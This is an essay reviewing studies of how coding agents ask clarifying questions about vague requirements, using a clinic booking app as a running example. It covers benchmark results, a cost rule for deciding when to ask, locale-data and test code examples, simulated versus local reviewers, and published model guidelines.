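*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from asking questions. Its 100 projects are based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. Each client had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and some files, and could question a simulated client, a model that had the complete requirements. A project counted as a success only if the software passed every acceptance test. The table shows the success rates of two inexpensive models.

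| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Some of this gain probably came from asking about technical details. The tests start each program in a particular way and expect its output in a particular form, and the agent often has to ask the client about both. A clinic owner would just open the app, so asking questions might help less in that case.

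The agents also stopped asking questions too early. Across nine models, they obtained full information on an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 67%, but the researchers had used it to extract the requirements and help write the tests, which may have favoured it. It cost an average of $5.39 per project, compared with 10 cents for Luna.

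The simulated client always had the answer, and a second model checked its replies for mistakes. A real owner may not know, for example, who shares a phone. Li and colleagues also left out design work that was hard to test objectively.

They suggest that agents did worse when they asked questions during coding because new answers got mixed up with old assumptions. But some gaps become visible only after work has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task refers to "countries in the Middle East", and users disagree about which countries those are. Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the planted problems when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it saw only the task description.

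The two results don't conflict, because the agents in SWE-Clar could also inspect the client's files before asking. A clinic that starts from nothing has no such files, but the agent could draft the data model first, since a rule about phone numbers would appear there. It could then ask its questions before writing the rest of the code. Neither study tested this order.

HiL-Bench also shows how much performance depends on noticing what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but 39% when it had to notice what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that one unresolved gap would cause failure, which makes these drops larger than they would be in ordinary work.

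Agents may not ask questions unless told to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents either a full description of a software fault or a vague summary. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the vague summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it asked no questions about 18% of them, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction. These models date from 2025, but adding a sentence about asking to the clinic's project instructions takes little effort.

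### Choosing the questions

A model could ask the clinic hundreds of questions, most of them pointless. *CONTRA* generates programs for different possible answers to each question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. In tests with four coding agents, it balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods compared.

One version of the clinic app could require a unique mobile number for each patient, and another could allow sharing. If a father registers and his daughter then uses the same number, the first version rejects her and the second accepts her, so whether to allow sharing is a question worth considering. If the comparison uses only one patient, both versions behave alike and the method would discard the question. Something also has to suggest the question before the versions can be compared.

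More reasoning may not solve this, because *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), the set of ambiguous programming problems used to test CONTRA, found that stronger reasoning doesn't consistently lead to better questions. Models also did much worse as the problems became more ambiguous, and the clinic's one-line request is very ambiguous. Training models on when to ask looks more promising. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for such training, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions in one test and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

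A difference in behaviour doesn't make a question important, since changing the colour of a button is a difference too. A simple rule is to ask if

*q* × *L* > *a*

where *q* is the chance that the default is wrong, *L* is the cost of correcting it later and *a* is the cost of answering now. Suppose an answer takes the owner one minute. If there is a 20% chance that families share phones, and repairing the records would take 40 hours, the expected loss is eight hours, so the agent should ask. If there is a 50% chance that the app shows dates in the wrong order, but the owner can change a setting in one minute, the expected loss is only half a minute. The agent should choose an order and mention it. (All of these figures are invented.)

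| Decision | If the default is wrong | Correcting it later | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May patients share a phone number? | Visits end up in the wrong patient's record | Rebuild the database and sort out old records | Ask |
| May relatives see the reason for a visit? | A relative learns a secret | Nobody can undo the disclosure | Ask, and hide the reason until then |
| Which country is the clinic in? | Wrong currency, holidays and legal rules | Easy for settings, harder for old invoices | Use a strong cue and say so, otherwise ask |
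| In what order should dates appear? | Patients may misread a date | Change one setting | Choose and mention it |
| What colour is the button? | Hardly anything | Change one line | Choose |

The owner also has to understand the question. A clinic owner may not know whether "phone" should be a unique key, but can probably say whether any patients share a phone. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user might not know, while Claude models asked how the software should behave. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six, because it first looked up what it could in the code.

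### Locale data and tests with local inputs

For formats, the agent often needs neither a question nor a guess. The Unicode Consortium's Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR) contains the usual formats for dates, numbers, currencies and names in hundreds of locales. Web browsers have much of this data built in, so a program only has to name the locale:

```javascript
const day = new Date(2026, 4, 4);   // 4 May (months count from 0)
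day.toLocaleDateString("en-US");    // "5/4/2026"
day.toLocaleDateString("en-GB");    // "04/05/2026"
day.toLocaleDateString("th-TH");    // "4/5/2569"
```

CLDR's data is free, but it helps only if the program uses it. If a model writes its own code to put the month before the day, CLDR can't correct the result. CLDR lists the weekend for each country, but not when a particular clinic opens.

Somebody still has to decide which parts of a name to collect. W3C's guidance on personal names advises developers to consider whether they need separate fields. If they don't, one field for the full name is enough, and the form can also ask what the person would like to be called. It also warns against rejecting names because they are short or contain spaces, hyphens or apostrophes.

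Automated tests can check whether the program follows this advice. In the following Python example, `app` stands for the clinic's program:

```python
import pytest

NAMES = ["Hartono", "Maria Schmidt", "Siobhán O'Brien", "山田太郎"]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", NAMES)
def test_name_survives_registration(app, name):
    patient = app.register(name=name, phone="0812 0000 0001")
    assert app.find(patient.id).name == name

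def test_family_can_share_a_phone(app):
    father = app.register(name="Hartono", phone="0812 0000 0002")
    daughter = app.register(name="Dewi", phone="0812 0000 0002")
    assert father.id != daughter.id
```

The name test fails if the app requires a last name or corrupts the Japanese characters. The phone test fails if the app requires a separate number for each patient. The agent can run tests like these after every change to catch any update that brings the old rule back.

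The programmer knew to test for shared phones only because somebody explained that families share them. Locale data and guidance on names would never have included this social practice. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may give every invented patient two names and a separate phone, and all the tests will pass. It is safer to get the test inputs from the receptionist. Somebody also has to update the tests when the rules change, as happened when the United Arab Emirates moved its weekend.

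### Local reviewers and simulated ones

Letting local people try a draft can also reveal such practices. The clinic could ask a daughter who makes bookings, an older patient and the receptionist to register, book for someone else and hide a visit from a relative. Simulated reviewers would be faster, but they are useful only if they react as local people do.

*Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for needless delays and paperwork, which patients may also encounter in a booking app. Earlier experiments in Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing had used software to infer people's emotions from their faces. Ni and colleagues had four models simulate 200 people for each place. Some simulations used no cultural information, while others described each person's background, used the language of the original experiment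 and included values based on Hofstede's national scores.

The researchers then compared the three strongest emotions in each group:

overlap = emotions on both lists / emotions on either list

If the model gets one of the three emotions right, the lists contain five different emotions and the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The table shows the average overlap without and with cultural information.

| Model | Germany, without | Germany, with | Mainland China, without | Mainland China, with |
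|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The GPT models matched the German results almost perfectly, but no model closely matched those from mainland China. Fear was among the three strongest emotions there, and every model missed it. Giving the models cultural information hardly helped, and it made Gemini's match for mainland China worse. People in Hong Kong showed no clear emotional pattern to compare with the models' results.

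This was a pilot study with one scenario, set in a university. The software that read people's faces may have made mistakes and may not work equally well everywhere, so a poor match could come from the human data as well as from the models.

Tests with simulated users can also underestimate or overestimate how well software works with real people. Seshadri and colleagues found that on the hardest tasks, a customer service agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On some medium tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with Americans. A clinic therefore couldn't correct a simulated review by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

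Local review can be inexpensive. Tenzer and colleagues paid 50 Japanese raters £4.50 each, or £225 in total, and the typical rater took 14 minutes. But strangers on a survey site can more easily judge whether an email sounds polite than how families use a particular clinic. The clinic's patients know more about that, although a few volunteers can't speak for everyone, and a receptionist might not criticise an app that the director likes.

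No study seems to have given the same AI-written program to both local people and simulated reviewers. Until one does, simulated reviewers and critique agents, such as the ethics advocate in the Saudi study, are best used to repeat checks that people have already thought of.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Both companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider standards that the user hasn't stated, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer wastes time, Claude should look for a way to ask questions while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

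In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions as appropriate. To illustrate a misunderstanding, it gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an August 2026 update whose main listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do, not cultural context.

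These documents state aims, and how far the models meet them has to be measured separately. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Another OpenAI model graded the results, and the test didn't include agents. A high average over many guidelines can also hide poor performance on one of them. In HiL-Bench, where GPT-5.4 worked as an agent, its questions resolved only about a quarter of the planted gaps.

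Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in real use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 13% of the cases where it stopped by itself, it did so because the request was vague or incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong time. The figures can't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't, and they don't separate cultural questions from technical ones.

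### Small tools and impatient users

One objection is that questions slow people down and that most requests are for small personal tools. Someone who wants a timer for their own kitchen shouldn't have to answer questions about calendars and family names. If the timer shows the wrong time format, they will notice at once and can ask for a change.

It isn't clear how common such tools are. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions didn't count them, but it found that only about a quarter of sessions were mainly about building something new. In much of the other work, existing code may already settle some of the questions.

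The same study found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, but this may not mean that they already settle what matters. A model counted the decisions from the transcripts, so if neither the owner nor the agent mentioned that phone numbers had to be unique, the rule probably didn't count as a decision.

Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. These experiments used simulated clients, so none measured how long real people took to answer or when they lost patience. Shin and colleagues propose design tools that pause on purpose, but no test has measured people's time or patience with those either.

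Small tools can also end up with more users than planned. A receptionist may ask for a private list of appointments and find a year later that the whole clinic depends on it. The agent could therefore begin by asking whether anyone else will use the tool or appear in its records. If not, as with the kitchen timer, it can start work. The receptionist's list will include patients, so the agent should next ask whether any of them share a phone.
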